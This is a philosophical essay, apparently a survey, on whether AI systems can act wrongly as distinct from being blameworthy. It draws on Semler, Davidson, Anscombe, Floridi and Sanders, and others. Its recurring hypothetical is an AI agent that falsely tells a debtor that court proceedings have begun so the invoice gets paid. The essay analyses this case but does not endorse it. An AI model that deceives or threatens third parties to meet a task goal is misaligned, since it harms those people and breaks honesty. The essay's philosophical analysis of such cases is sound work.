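# Intentional Action and Moral Concepts as Conditions for AI Systems to Act Rightly or Wrongly

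## The difference between acting wrongly and being to blame

Moral agency is what a being has if its conduct can be morally right or wrong. A healthy adult has it, but a hurricane does not. Philosophers have long argued over what moral agency consists in, and for the past two decades over whether a machine could have it. The newer debate is difficult partly because some writers use "moral agent" to mean a being that can do wrong, while others mean a being that people can justly blame. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis in philosophy, Semler (2025) separates the two uses. On Semler's account, a being must be capable of intentional action and have moral concepts, such as the concept of a promise or of cruelty, to act wrongly, and it must meet further conditions to deserve blame.

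Suppose a firm gives an AI agent access to its email and files and tells it to get an overdue invoice paid by Friday. The agent searches the files for any record of legal action against the customer and finds none. It then writes to the customer saying that court proceedings have begun, and the customer pays.

If a clerk had done this, we would say that the clerk lied to get money and that the lie was wrong. Of the AI agent, one might say instead that the system malfunctioned. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) illustrates the difference: someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, whereas a thermometer with a false reading is malfunctioning, not mistaken. But "malfunction" is an awkward fit for the debt letter. Semler points out that people who say a computer is doing the wrong thing usually mean that it is failing at its function, and here the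 invoice got paid. One can reply that honesty was also part of the function, which would make the letter a product defect, like a brake that fails. The dispute is over whether calling it a defect leaves anything out.

### What kind of system wrote the letter

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, or parameters, developers set by training. In the first stage of training, the network receives some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In Semler's example, "My pet named Muffin is a", a good model gives "dog" and "cat" high probabilities and "suitcase" a low one. When the prediction misses the word that followed, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this over billions of steps. Developers then usually train the model further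 on examples of good answers and on scores that reflect human preferences, so that helpful and rule-abiding outputs become more likely.

To produce text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The program may take the most probable token every time, but more often it draws at random from a shortlist of likely ones, so the same prompt can yield different outputs, as Keshet explains. "Reasoning" models work the same way but write out intermediate steps before they answer.

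An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools and memory so that it can carry out a task in steps. In the debt letter example, one tool searches files and another sends email. The model's output triggers a search, the results go back into its input, and the loop continues until the task ends. Calling this system an agent does not show that it is one in the philosophical sense. Semler quotes a standard computing textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that describes an agent as just something that acts. It is also expected to operate autonomously, perceive its surroundings and pursue goals. Philosophers usually require more, that the thing acts and does not merely behave.

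They also distinguish a moral agent from a moral patient, a being that others can wrong or whose interests count morally. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. According to Semler, the common view is that every moral agent must also be a moral patient, but the thesis leaves this open. Requiring moral agents to be moral patients would assume something that needs its own argument, for instance that only a being that can feel is able to act wrongly. The customer in the example is certainly a moral patient, and we can judge the letter without deciding whether the AI agent is one too.

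### Two levels of moral agency

The lower of Semler's two levels is the deontic moral agent, a being whose actions can be judged right, wrong, permitted or required. This kind of judgement, called deontic evaluation, differs from judging an outcome good or bad. A world of a million unhappy people is worse than a world of a million happy ones, but only someone who brings about the worse world could be acting wrongly.

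A responsible moral agent, the higher level of moral agent, can also be held accountable, and so praised or blamed. Every responsible moral agent is also a deontic agent, because an agent must be able to act rightly or wrongly before it can be held accountable for what it does. A deontic agent may not be responsible, though, because responsibility requires responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding as well as intentional action and moral concepts. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that none of these four capacities requires consciousness.

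The case for separating wrongdoing from blame rests largely on examples of people who seem able to act wrongly without being to blame. Lennie, in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, is an adult with a serious cognitive impairment who kills animals, and near the end a woman, without explicitly meaning to. He knows to some extent that he has done wrong. Semler, who takes the example from the philosopher Michael McKenna, holds that Lennie's acts are wrong but that he is not responsible for them. The example is a little awkward for the thesis because, if wrongdoing requires intentional action and Lennie never meant to kill, the wrong must lie in something he did mean to do, such as keeping hold.

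A child is a clearer case. If Suzie punches a classmate, adults say that the punch was wrong and expect her to follow basic moral rules, but neither custom nor law holds her to account as it would a grown woman. Whether the same is true of a psychopath depends on how we describe him. If he knows which acts are wrong but never sees this as a reason to hold back, Semler argues, it would be strange to say that he does nothing wrong when he hurts people, and also strange to hold him fully responsible. Semler acknowledges that this description is an assumption, since there are few studies, and fewer still of clinical psychopaths, the findings often conflict, and nobody knows whether the subjects believe the moral judgements they report.

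In the last case, an ordinary adult, Kanav, steals a coworker's dog because a blackmailer coerces him. Semler says people would withhold blame but still call the theft wrong. That depends on how strong the coercion is. Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, observes that we want our wrongs to have been justified and, failing that, excused. According to Darwall (2017), in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, a justification counts against the action's being wrong, while an excuse tends to defeat blame but leaves the action wrong. If the blackmailer had threatened to burn down a house with people inside, taking the dog was arguably right, and there was no wrong to excuse. Semler's example needs a threat serious enough to excuse the theft but not to justify it, and many threats meet that condition.

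### Whether the lower level is real

Semler treats deontic moral agency as a separate category from responsibility. A critic could accept all these verdicts and still deny this, saying that children are partly responsible and that "deontic moral agency" is just a name for a smaller degree of the responsibility adults have. Semler answers that responsibility comes in degrees, whereas a being's actions either are or aren't open to moral judgement, even though a particular action can be right in one respect and wrong in another.

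That alone does not answer the critic. A yes-or-no status can rest on a graded capacity, as the right to vote rests on a maturity that develops gradually, and perhaps a being becomes open to moral judgement as soon as it has any responsibility at all. The dog thief example is a stronger argument. Kanav's theft is wrong although he bears no responsibility for it, and Semler infers that there could be a being that is never responsible for the wrongs it does. The critic can reply that the theft counts as wrong only because Kanav is in general a responsible person. Semler finds this backwards, since it makes a sophisticated capacity a precondition of a simpler one even when the sophisticated one is not in use.

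The complaint is reasonable, though some acts that look simple are possible only for someone who meets demanding conditions. A toddler who shoves a bishop sideways has not made an illegal move, because only someone who is playing chess can make one. It remains an open question what is required to act rightly or wrongly. Semler says it takes intentional action and moral concepts, while the critic says it takes accountability.

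Another critic holds that talk of children's wrongs is not literal. People say that computers do the wrong thing, and nobody takes this as a moral accusation. Telling a child "that was wrong" may likewise be only a way of teaching. Semler replies that Suzie is made up, so there is nobody to teach, yet readers still judge that her punch was wrong. Adults also say that psychopaths and people with severe cognitive impairments do wrong, even though teaching will not turn them into responsible agents.

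The reply does not cover every use of moral talk, which also has audiences other than the wrongdoer. Calling a psychopath's assault wrong can comfort the victim and restate the rule for everyone else. But it does both because people take the statement to be true. The victim would get little comfort from it if everyone present understood it as a figure of speech.

### Philosophers who tie wrongness to blame

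Many writers build accountability into the definition of a moral agent. Brey (2014) says that moral agents are traditionally understood as beings that others can hold morally responsible, that know right from wrong and that choose their actions freely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people describe AI in human terms, defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for one's conduct. Semler could accept these definitions by giving up the term "moral agent" and keeping the category. But Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, makes the stronger claim that anything subject to moral standards is accountable under them. If Himma is right, nothing belongs to the lower level, because anything that can act wrongly is also accountable.

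Stephen Darwall defends that link as a conceptual truth: an act is wrong if, and only if, it is of a kind that would be blameworthy to perform without adequate excuse. John Stuart Mill had earlier held that we call nothing wrong unless we think the person ought to be punished for it, if only by their own conscience. *Obligations of Feeling* begins from that passage. More recently, Mason (2023) argues in a doctoral thesis that to act wrongly is to breach standards that the agent would be blameworthy for breaching without a moral excuse.

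These writers can all account for the dog thief, who has an excuse, but they have more difficulty with a being that nobody could ever properly blame. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in treating blame as an implicit demand, and adds that we can intelligibly address a demand only to someone we suppose able to govern their will by recognising that the demand is legitimate. A psychopath of the kind Semler describes may lack this ability. If he does, it seems to follow that morality demands nothing of him and that, strictly speaking, he does no wrong when he beats someone up, which few people will believe.

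A defender of the link between wrongness and blame could soften it by treating immaturity or impairment as a standing excuse. Suzie's punch would then be wrong, because she would deserve blame for it if she lacked the excuse. But the same reasoning threatens to make a lion's killing of a gazelle wrong, since the lion would also be to blame were it not for its incapacity. The defender therefore has to say which beings have an excuse and which fall outside morality altogether. The possession of moral concepts is a natural place to draw that line, but drawing it there concedes most of what Semler wants.

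So Semler's replies answer the charge of loose talk but do not refute Darwall's principle. Anyone who holds that principle strictly, however, must give up some firm convictions about psychopaths and perhaps about children. The two proposed capacities still matter on the strict view, because Himma's list of requirements for accountability includes being able to perform acts and having a minimal grasp of concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". A system that lacked either could not do wrong on Himma's view or on Semler's. They disagree about what else it would need, and Semler does not claim that the two capacities are enough.

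### Machines that cannot be responsible

In an abstract for the University of Oxford's *DPhil Seminar* (2023), Semler noted that people who oppose autonomous weapons or computer judges often object that AI systems are not moral agents. This objection often rests on the argument that moral agents must be responsible and machines cannot be. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) calls it "almost a foregone conclusion" that robots cannot be morally responsible, but then questions it.

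The usual way to support the second step is to name a capacity that responsibility requires and robots lack. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) collected several such arguments, including Robert Sparrow's that robots cannot suffer and so cannot meaningfully be rewarded or punished. Hakli and Mäkelä saw that this strategy is weak because engineers can always promise to build the missing capacity into the next model. For the sake of argument, they therefore granted a robot all the capacities in question, including consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on its values and adopt the ones it finds best supported by reasons. They argued that even this robot might not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how a being came by its values.

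Here they drew on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who describes two people with identical mental capacities. One acquired hers authentically, and the other owes hers to outside manipulation. Mele considers only the first autonomous, and an engineered robot resembles the second. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) defended the same conclusion again in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders gave an early answer to arguments of this sort in 2004: there is more to moral evaluation than responsibility. Their example was Oedipus, who was the source of an evil for which he was not responsible. Semler accepts the answer but doubts the example, since Oedipus plausibly does have the capacity for responsibility. The distinction between the two levels means the example is no longer needed. A proof that machines cannot be responsible would show that they are not responsible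 moral agents, but it would leave open whether they can act wrongly. The robot that Hakli and Mäkelä imagine is a better illustration than Oedipus. It reflects on its values and foresees the consequences of what it does, yet if their argument is sound, it cannot be to blame. If it sent the debt letter in full knowledge, it would be odd to call that a malfunction.

Keshet's argument could rule out acting wrongly as well as being to blame. Keshet holds that responsibility requires the ability to make commitments and stand by them, which in turn requires states that mean something to the system itself and an ability to take actions as one's own. In Keshet's view, language models have neither, because drawing a token from a probability distribution is not choosing, and so they are not responsible. Keshet does allow that people can evaluate the outputs by norms, but this is a much weaker idea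 than Semler's lower level, since it applies to anything whose outputs can be correct or incorrect. And if nothing in a language model means anything to the model, it is doubtful that the model has intentions either, in which case it is not even a deontic moral agent. The premise that nothing means anything to the model is a claim about minds and has to be tested as one. Semler also concludes, by a different route, that AI systems lacked beliefs, desires and intentions when the thesis appeared.

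*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarises the mixed grounds on which sceptics deny moral agency to current systems, including that they lack consciousness, moral understanding and intentionality, and that they cannot act for reasons. On Semler's account, a system that lacked only moral understanding could still do wrong but would not be responsible for it, while a system that lacked intentionality could neither do wrong nor be responsible.

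### Wrongs for which nobody answers

The difference between acting wrongly and being to blame matters in practice because of what writers on technology call responsibility gaps, where no one can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias raised this problem in 2004. He argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible, and the machine cannot be held responsible either. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses the makers, but thinks gaps can arise even when everyone involved took proper care.

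List, adapting a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, says a responsibility gap occurs when an entity that can act, but that nobody treats as responsible, does something for which no one else is fully responsible, and a normal human being who had done the same would have been responsible. One of List's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List proposes treating the company itself as responsible, and tentatively extends this proposal to some possible AI systems.

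Semler cites the same definition and then narrows its application with two cases. In the first, a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security, and the giraffe takes the money. The manager is to blame for the appointment, but the giraffe did no wrong. It did not even steal, because stealing is a moral concept that giraffes lack. The loss therefore involves no further wrong for anyone to account for. In the second case, an official puts a child in charge of welfare payments, and the child distributes them unfairly. The official did wrong here too, but only this case leaves a genuine gap, because the child's unfair distribution is itself a wrong and nobody is accountable for it.

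List's definition does not separate the two cases, since a giraffe can act and a human thief would be responsible. List concedes in a footnote that animals' actions would count as gaps, but replies that not all gaps are equally worrying. This broader definition may be more useful to a court or regulator, because they can apply it before anyone has settled what the machine can understand. Semler's version, however, explains why some gaps should trouble people more than others. Semler adds that even a genuine gap may matter little if the humans involved bear enough responsibility for their own part.

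In the debt letter case, those humans are easy to find. According to List, people become responsible for what an AI system does by knowingly operating it, authorising its use, or designing it. Someone at the firm gave the agent the mailbox and the deadline, and someone at a developer trained the model. Suppose they all took reasonable care. If the system has no intentions, the false letter is an accident, and the customer's loss is like damage from a burst pipe. If it has intentions but no moral concepts, it is like the giraffe in that it acted, but "lie", as a moral charge, misdescribes what it did. If it has both, then on Semler's account it may well have lied, and the customer has suffered a wrong for which no human or machine is to blame.

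## Why intentional action and moral concepts are the proposed conditions

Semler arrives at the two conditions by elimination, asking why most things are not moral agents. Rocks, sunflowers and hurricanes do not act at all. Lions and toddlers do act but, in Semler's view, not in a way that morality can judge. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Causing harm is not enough to make something a moral agent. A patch of ice on a pavement can make a pedestrian slip and hurt their back, but the ice has done nothing wrong.
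2. What the ice lacks is the ability to act, and the kind of action that matters is intentional action, which flows from beliefs, desires and intentions.
3. Acting is not enough either, even when the consequences are serious. A lion acts when it kills a gazelle, but the kill is not wrong.
4. Conforming to moral norms does not make up the difference. A toddler may share his toys only because sharing gets him playmates, and he would stop if refusing got him more playtime.
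5. Moral concepts do make up the difference. A being that has them can act for moral reasons, and it would be unfair to hold a being without them to moral standards, because it could not make sense of what they demand.
6. So a being whose actions can be right or wrong must be capable of intentional action and must possess moral concepts.

Semler admits that the first step will not persuade a strict consequentialist, who thinks only outcomes matter and so could say that agency makes no moral difference. But most consequentialists use outcomes to rank an agent's options, and a patch of ice has no options. One objection to the second step is that some philosophers describe bacteria and simple learning programs as agents. Semler replies that even if they are right, what a bacterium does is too unlike what a person does to count as wrongdoing.

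The lion killing a gazelle is an imperfect example because the lion has to eat. A starving person who killed a gazelle would do nothing wrong either, so the kill may be innocent for reasons unrelated to the lion's mind. A better example is a male lion that takes over a pride and kills its predecessor's cubs. It is not short of food, and a man who killed his stepchildren in this way would be a murderer. Yet hardly anyone thinks the lion acts wrongly, and the obvious explanation is Semler's, that lions have no concept of wrongness.

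The toddler example needs a similar correction. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price only because it is good for business. Kant denied that this honesty had moral worth, but the shopkeeper still does the right thing, so self-interest cannot be why the toddler's sharing is beyond moral judgement. The difference must be that the shopkeeper can think of overcharging a child as cheating, whether or not he does, while the toddler cannot yet think of anything in moral terms.

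### Whether fairness bears on wrongness or on blame

The positive reason for requiring moral concepts is the one about fairness, in a formulation Semler calls crude. But fairness governs how we treat others. If a candidate has to take an exam in a language she cannot read, it is unfair to fail her, but her answers are still wrong. Similarly, it might be unfair to hold a lion to account for killing the cubs even though killing them was wrong. The premise would then support a condition on blame, when Semler needs one on wrongness. Himma would see no gap between blame and wrongness, but Semler's two levels require one.

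A better defence of the premise is that moral requirements are instructions, and a being that could never recognise an instruction can neither follow nor flout it. Its behaviour can only happen to match what the instruction requires. Similarly, a cat that walked across an exam paper and left marks beside some of the options would not have got any questions wrong, because unlike a candidate, it does not know what a question is. Saying that we should excuse the lion would imply that it had done something wrong.

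This defence appeals to intelligibility instead of fairness. If a moral requirement applied only to beings that could govern themselves by it as well as understand it, the psychopath would do no wrong, as on Darwall's view. Semler therefore needs the weaker claim that understanding what morality requires is enough. Darwall could ask why understanding matters if it cannot guide what a being does, and the appeal to fairness does not answer this.

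### Morality without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend what they call "mind-less morality", in which neither of Semler's conditions is necessary. They hold that an action is open to moral assessment if it can cause good or evil, and that any agent capable of such action is a moral agent. The ice does not meet their definition of an agent, which has three requirements. An agent must be interactive, so that it and its surroundings act on each other. It must be autonomous, able to change its own state without an outside stimulus. It must also be adaptable, so that experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

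Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with a hospital in which one entity, H, kills a patient and another, W, cures her. Both respond to new information, could have acted differently, and can revise their general procedures. One is a human being and the other is a machine. Floridi and Sanders say that a reader who cannot tell which is which should accept that both are moral agents.

Whether something meets the three criteria depends on the level of abstraction, their term for the set of features an observer chooses to consider. One example they give is Menace, a device for learning to play noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position, holding coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, then adds beads of that colour after a win and removes one after a loss. Menace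 is an agent at the level of abstraction of someone who watches a series of games and sees its strategy improve, but not at that of someone who looks inside the boxes and sees a fixed rule for updating the beads.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this relativity to argue against them by separating the user's view of a system from the designer's. If a table that the system cannot modify controls what it does, the designer can see that it is not a moral agent and bears full responsibility for its behaviour. The AI agent that wrote the false debt letter is hard to classify this way, because a language model's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, but notes that the agent writes to its memory can change what it does later. The customer might well consider it adaptable while the developer does not, and it would be odd if the wrongness of the letter depended on whose view we took.

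Critics object that Floridi and Sanders's agents may have no intentions. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody has privileged access to the mental states of others, so moral assessment should start from what we can observe. In their view, we should ask whether an agent meant what it did only when we want to know if it is responsible. But mental states are not irrelevant just because they are hard to observe. Courts routinely infer intentions from conduct, partly to establish what the defendant did. If a nurse gives a fatal dose because someone switched the labels, her lack of intent means that she did not commit murder, not that she committed murder with a good excuse.

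Oedipus, their example of a moral agent without responsibility, does not help them either. He meant to kill the man he met on the road, and his horror on learning the truth shows that he had the concepts of parricide and incest. He did not know that the man was his father, but this does not support the idea that something without a mind can do evil. Their example of the search-and-rescue dog is closer to what they need, since for the dog the search is a game. Still, few people would say that the dog does its duty, though most would agree that it does a great deal of good.

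Porter, in a doctoral thesis on responsibility for harm by autonomous systems, proposes a "mosquito test": no account of moral agency should include a mosquito that gives a sleeping person malaria. Mindless morality probably fails this test, since a mosquito responds to its surroundings, moves of its own accord and can learn a little. Porter also distinguishes three meanings of "artificial moral agent": a system that can harm beings who matter morally, a system that can act morally, and a participant in a larger network whose combined actions cause harm. Floridi and Sanders care a good deal about the network, because large teams build modern software and it is often hard to find one person responsible for it. The sanctions they propose for a harmful program suit this concern: monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it, or deleting it without a backup. An engineer could do all of this to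 the debt-collecting agent without deciding whether it had done wrong.

### Moor's four kinds and Powers's reasons

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor divides ethical agents into four kinds instead of setting a single threshold. Ethical impact agents have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intends them, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have built-in safeguards, like a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents apply general principles to many situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adults, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor advises engineers to aim for explicit ethical agents because they are interesting enough to matter but not so sophisticated that they might never exist.

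Semler objects that only full ethical agents, as Moor defines them, are moral agents, because the others have no mental states. This is clearly right about the watch and the cash machine, but less clear about explicit ethical agents. Moor describes these as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", which sounds much like acting for a moral reason. Moor also proposes that we understand such a robot by ascribing to it beliefs in certain principles and a desire to do the right thing. But in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) says that an explicit ethical agent might only act as if it had principles, and that we can ascribe beliefs to it purely to predict what it will do. Semler's objection stands if the robot has beliefs only in this predictive sense, but if its beliefs and desires are real, it plausibly meets both of Semler's conditions.

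Moor defends the idea of a robot that does ethics without consciousness by comparing it to a chess computer, which plays well without being conscious. The comparison supports less than it seems to, because a chess move is good or bad regardless of who or what makes it, and Semler and Floridi disagree about whether the same is true of right and wrong.

Porter cites the philosopher Thomas Powers, who thinks machines can have the feature that sceptics say they lack. For Powers, a moral agent is something that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient, and reasons consist of intentional states, such as a belief about where a person is and a desire to hurt him. Suppose a computer kills a man named Jones. Powers thinks we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if its representations of where Jones stood and of Jones as someone to be killed caused the lethal behaviour,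 but not if an electrical surge had flipped the switches. The states must also be the computer's own, unlike a warning on a screen, whose meaning comes from the people who write and read it.

Powers thus keeps something close to Semler's first condition and drops the second. The lion therefore counts as a moral agent, because it acts from its own reasons and harms a gazelle. Powers expects future computers to recognise other beings as moral patients and act to protect them. Requiring this recognition would exclude the lion, but it would also bring back Semler's second condition, because a being that recognises others as moral patients already has a moral concept.

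Parthemore and Whitby ask for much more than Semler. They hold that a moral agent needs conceptual abilities well beyond those of most beings that have concepts, including "a well-developed moral space of reasons", or roughly an understanding of which moral reasons count for and against what. It must also be able to communicate its moral agency through some system of signs. Much of their disagreement with Semler comes from how they define moral agency. Their earlier paper, *What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?*, defines it by whether others can appropriately hold the agent responsible, and a being that has to answer for its conduct does need to follow and give reasons. Suzie, the child who punched a classmate, could hardly explain how one moral reason outweighs another, but knowing that hitting people is wrong seems enough for her to have done wrong.

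### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has to decide whether to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck's upbringing has taught him that he should, but his feelings lead him to protect Jim, even though he believes he is doing wrong. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to the features that make helping Jim right. Semler accepts this but denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck is a teenager whose moral understanding is not yet developed enough for him to be responsible.

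Huck has the concept of wrong but applies it to the wrong thing. People misapply moral concepts because they hold a false moral belief, as Huck does, or because they are ignorant of a fact, as Oedipus was, and in either case someone could correct the mistake. A lion makes no such mistake because it has no moral concepts to misapply. An AI agent that classes a false threat of court proceedings as ordinary business practice may have the concept of a lie but draw its boundary in the wrong place, so the error does not show that it lacks the concept.

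Huck's case still poses a problem for the reasoning behind the condition. Semler says that moral concepts enable a being to act for moral reasons, but Huck's concept of wrong contributes nothing to his good deed and nearly prevents it. A similar boy who was never taught to think of anything as right or wrong might hide Jim out of the same fellow feeling. If Huck acts for a moral reason, this boy seems to as well. One could answer that the boy must at least think that giving Jim up would betray a friend, and that betrayal is a moral concept too. That is plausible for humans, who seldom feel loyalty without some such thought, but less plausible for animals.

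### Animals that seem to act well

In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at a zoo near Chicago and lost consciousness. A gorilla called Binti Jua picked him up and carried him to where the staff could reach him. Mark Rowlands thinks animals can do things like this for moral reasons. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* (2012), he calls a being a moral subject if moral considerations at least sometimes motivate it, and argues that emotions with moral content can provide that motivation. On his account, an animal that acts from compassion need not be able to think that suffering is bad. It is enough that the emotion responds to suffering that is in fact bad. In IAI's interview *Animal Morality*, he points out that people sometimes act this way too, when they help someone out of unreflective concern.

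Some scientists prefer more mundane explanations, such as that Binti Jua may have mistaken the boy for a toy. Rowlands replies that explanations of animal behaviour that leave out emotions are often not remotely plausible, and that some of the mundane explanations could be true even if the animal also acted partly from a moral emotion. If Rowlands is right, Semler overlooked a candidate when arguing by elimination, because concern for others can connect an action with morality before the agent has any moral concepts.

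It does not follow that the gorilla acted rightly in the sense at issue. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Rowlands's *Can Animals Be Moral?*, Rowlands places moral subjects between moral agents and moral patients and does not hold them responsible for what they do. That leaves open whether their actions can be right or wrong. Cruelty is a better test of this than kindness. If compassion can make a gorilla's rescue right, spite should be able to make an attack wrong, so a chimpanzee that bites a smaller one out of spite does wrong just as Suzie does. Many people who would call Binti Jua kind will resist that conclusion.

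Their reluctance more likely comes from a difference between "kind" and "wrong" than from not wanting to blame a chimpanzee. The same people call Suzie's punch and the psychopath's assault wrong while withholding full blame from both, so they can separate wrongness from blame. Kindness is a quality of the motive, and a being can have it without any idea of kindness. "Wrong" and "required" compare an action with a standard that applies to the one who acts, which seems to presuppose some grasp of standards. On this view, Rowlands may have shown that animals can be good, but moral concepts remain necessary for acting wrongly. Semler allows that any animals that turn out to have moral concepts would be deontic moral agents.

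### What else acting wrongly may require

Semler calls the two capacities the core necessary conditions and does not claim that they are jointly sufficient. Control may be a further condition. A man with a compulsion to steal may intend each theft and know that stealing is wrong. If he cannot do otherwise, anyone who thinks that "ought" implies "can" must deny that he acts wrongly. Semler treats control as a condition on responsibility. This fits the case of Kanav, who was coerced into stealing a dog but could have refused, better than it fits a being that never has any alternative.

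The two capacities may also have to be connected. Suppose an AI agent consists of two programs. One plans and carries out tasks, and we assume that it acts intentionally. The other sorts documents by their moral content, and we assume that it has moral concepts, but the planner never receives its verdicts. The whole system has both capacities. Yet when it sends the debt letter, it is in much the same position as the lion, because its understanding of lying cannot affect what the planner decides to send.

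It is harder to say how strong the connection must be. Semler's verdicts hold if a being need only be able to bring moral concepts to mind when it decides. The psychopath whom Semler describes does wrong by this standard when he hurts people, since he can know that the assault is wrong while he plans it. He would do no wrong if moral concepts had to affect what a being wants. Even under the weaker requirement, testing an AI agent's planning and its grasp of moral words separately would not be enough, because the two-program system could pass both tests.

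## What makes a piece of behaviour an intentional action

Someone who fakes a sneeze to interrupt a speech acts intentionally, while someone who really sneezes does not, even if the two sound identical. Philosophers of action disagree about what makes the difference. Semler does not choose between their theories, because even the rivals to the standard theory give beliefs, desires and intentions some role in action. The choice matters more to anyone examining an AI system, because what to look for depends on the theory.

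### Davidson on reasons and causes

The standard theory goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that people act intentionally when their reason for doing something causes them to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, a sense of duty and passing whims. In one of Davidson's examples, James goes to church because he wants to please his mother and thinks that going will please her.

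James might have this reason to go but go only to hear the organ, in which case it would not be the reason he went. Davidson saw no better way to explain the difference between having a reason and acting for it than to say that the belief and the attitude cause James to go only when he goes for that reason.

Davidson also noticed that the same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man comes home and flips a switch to light the room, which alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. On Davidson's view, the man has done one thing, which we can describe in several ways. He flipped the switch intentionally, but he did not alert the prowler intentionally, because nothing he wanted or believed gave him a reason to. Alerting the prowler is still an action of his, because an action need only be "intentional under some description", in the phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia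 of Philosophy quotes.

The same distinction applies to the debt letter. If the AI agent acts at all, it may have written to the customer intentionally without intentionally telling a falsehood. It had searched the files and found no legal action, but perhaps that result had no influence on the wording, and it wrote that court proceedings had begun only because such sentences are common in demand letters. To show that it lied, we would need evidence that it took the sentence to be false and wrote it so that the customer would believe it.

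### The climber who loses his grip

Davidson's own example of a climber shows that causation is not enough either. The climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to rid himself of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused his grip to loosen, and they would have given him a reason to loosen it, yet he did not loosen it intentionally.

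Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also occur outside the agent's body. In Daniel Bennett's example, a man shoots at his victim and misses by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the course the agent had reasoned out beforehand. His proposal excludes the pig case, since the stampede was no part of the gunman's plan. It helps less with the climber, because the deviation there occurs between his wish and the movement of his hands. Adding a desire to loosen his grip would not solve the problem, since that desire might unnerve him too.

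Davidson despaired of specifying the right kind of causation. *On deviant causal chains* holds that no general criterion is needed. That seems fair for everyday life, since people can usually tell a slip from a decision. Harry Frankfurt proposed instead that someone acts when they are guiding the movement. On his account, the climber is not acting, because he is not guiding his hands.

An AI agent could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose it drafts the false threat, considers at length whether to send it, and decides not to. The reasoning exceeds the agent's input limit, so the software cuts the last part, which contained the decision, and the draft goes out. The agent's goal of getting paid and its information that a threat would work both helped cause the email, and together they gave it a reason to send it. But the agent did not choose to send the email, just as the climber did not choose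 to let go. Someone who knew only the goal and the result would miss this.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, suggests that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. She does not look for a mental cause. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social".

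Extracts in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* show how Anscombe separates reasons from other causes. Someone asked why they knocked a cup off the table might say that they thought they saw a face at the window and it made them jump, which gives a cause but not a reason. A killer who explains his act by saying "He killed my father" gives a reason. Both answers mention something in the past, so timing does not distinguish them. Someone who answers "for no particular reason" still accepts the question "why?", whereas someone who answers "I was not aware I was doing that" rejects it. For instance, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank belongs to Smith.

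In Anscombe's most famous example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has poisoned the water at its source and told him so. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews, and he hopes that better men will replace them. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the cistern, and he is filling the cistern to poison the people inside. Each answer describes the same action more broadly and gives the purpose of what came before. His arm also casts a shadow on a rockery and the pump clicks out a rhythm, but he hasn't noticed either, so it makes no sense to ask him why he is doing these things.

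The man knows he is pumping without having to watch his arm. Anscombe calls this knowledge without observation, and she illustrates it with a man who buys groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the groceries do not match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they do not match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. Knowledge of what you are doing intentionally is like the shopper's list, because what you do is supposed to match it.

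A language model's statements about its behaviour could be of either kind. If it writes that it will email the customer, and then does so because it wrote this, the statement works like the shopper's list. If it reads a log and infers a plausible motive for the letter, it is in the detective's position, and anyone else with the log could infer the motive equally well.

Anscombe's knowledge requirement may be too strict. In another example of Davidson's, a man presses hard on a typewriter to make ten carbon copies and doubts that he is succeeding. If all ten come out, he has made them intentionally without knowing he was doing so. A defender of the requirement could reply that the man at least knew that he was typing and why. That answers the example, but it means that people need not know everything they do intentionally.

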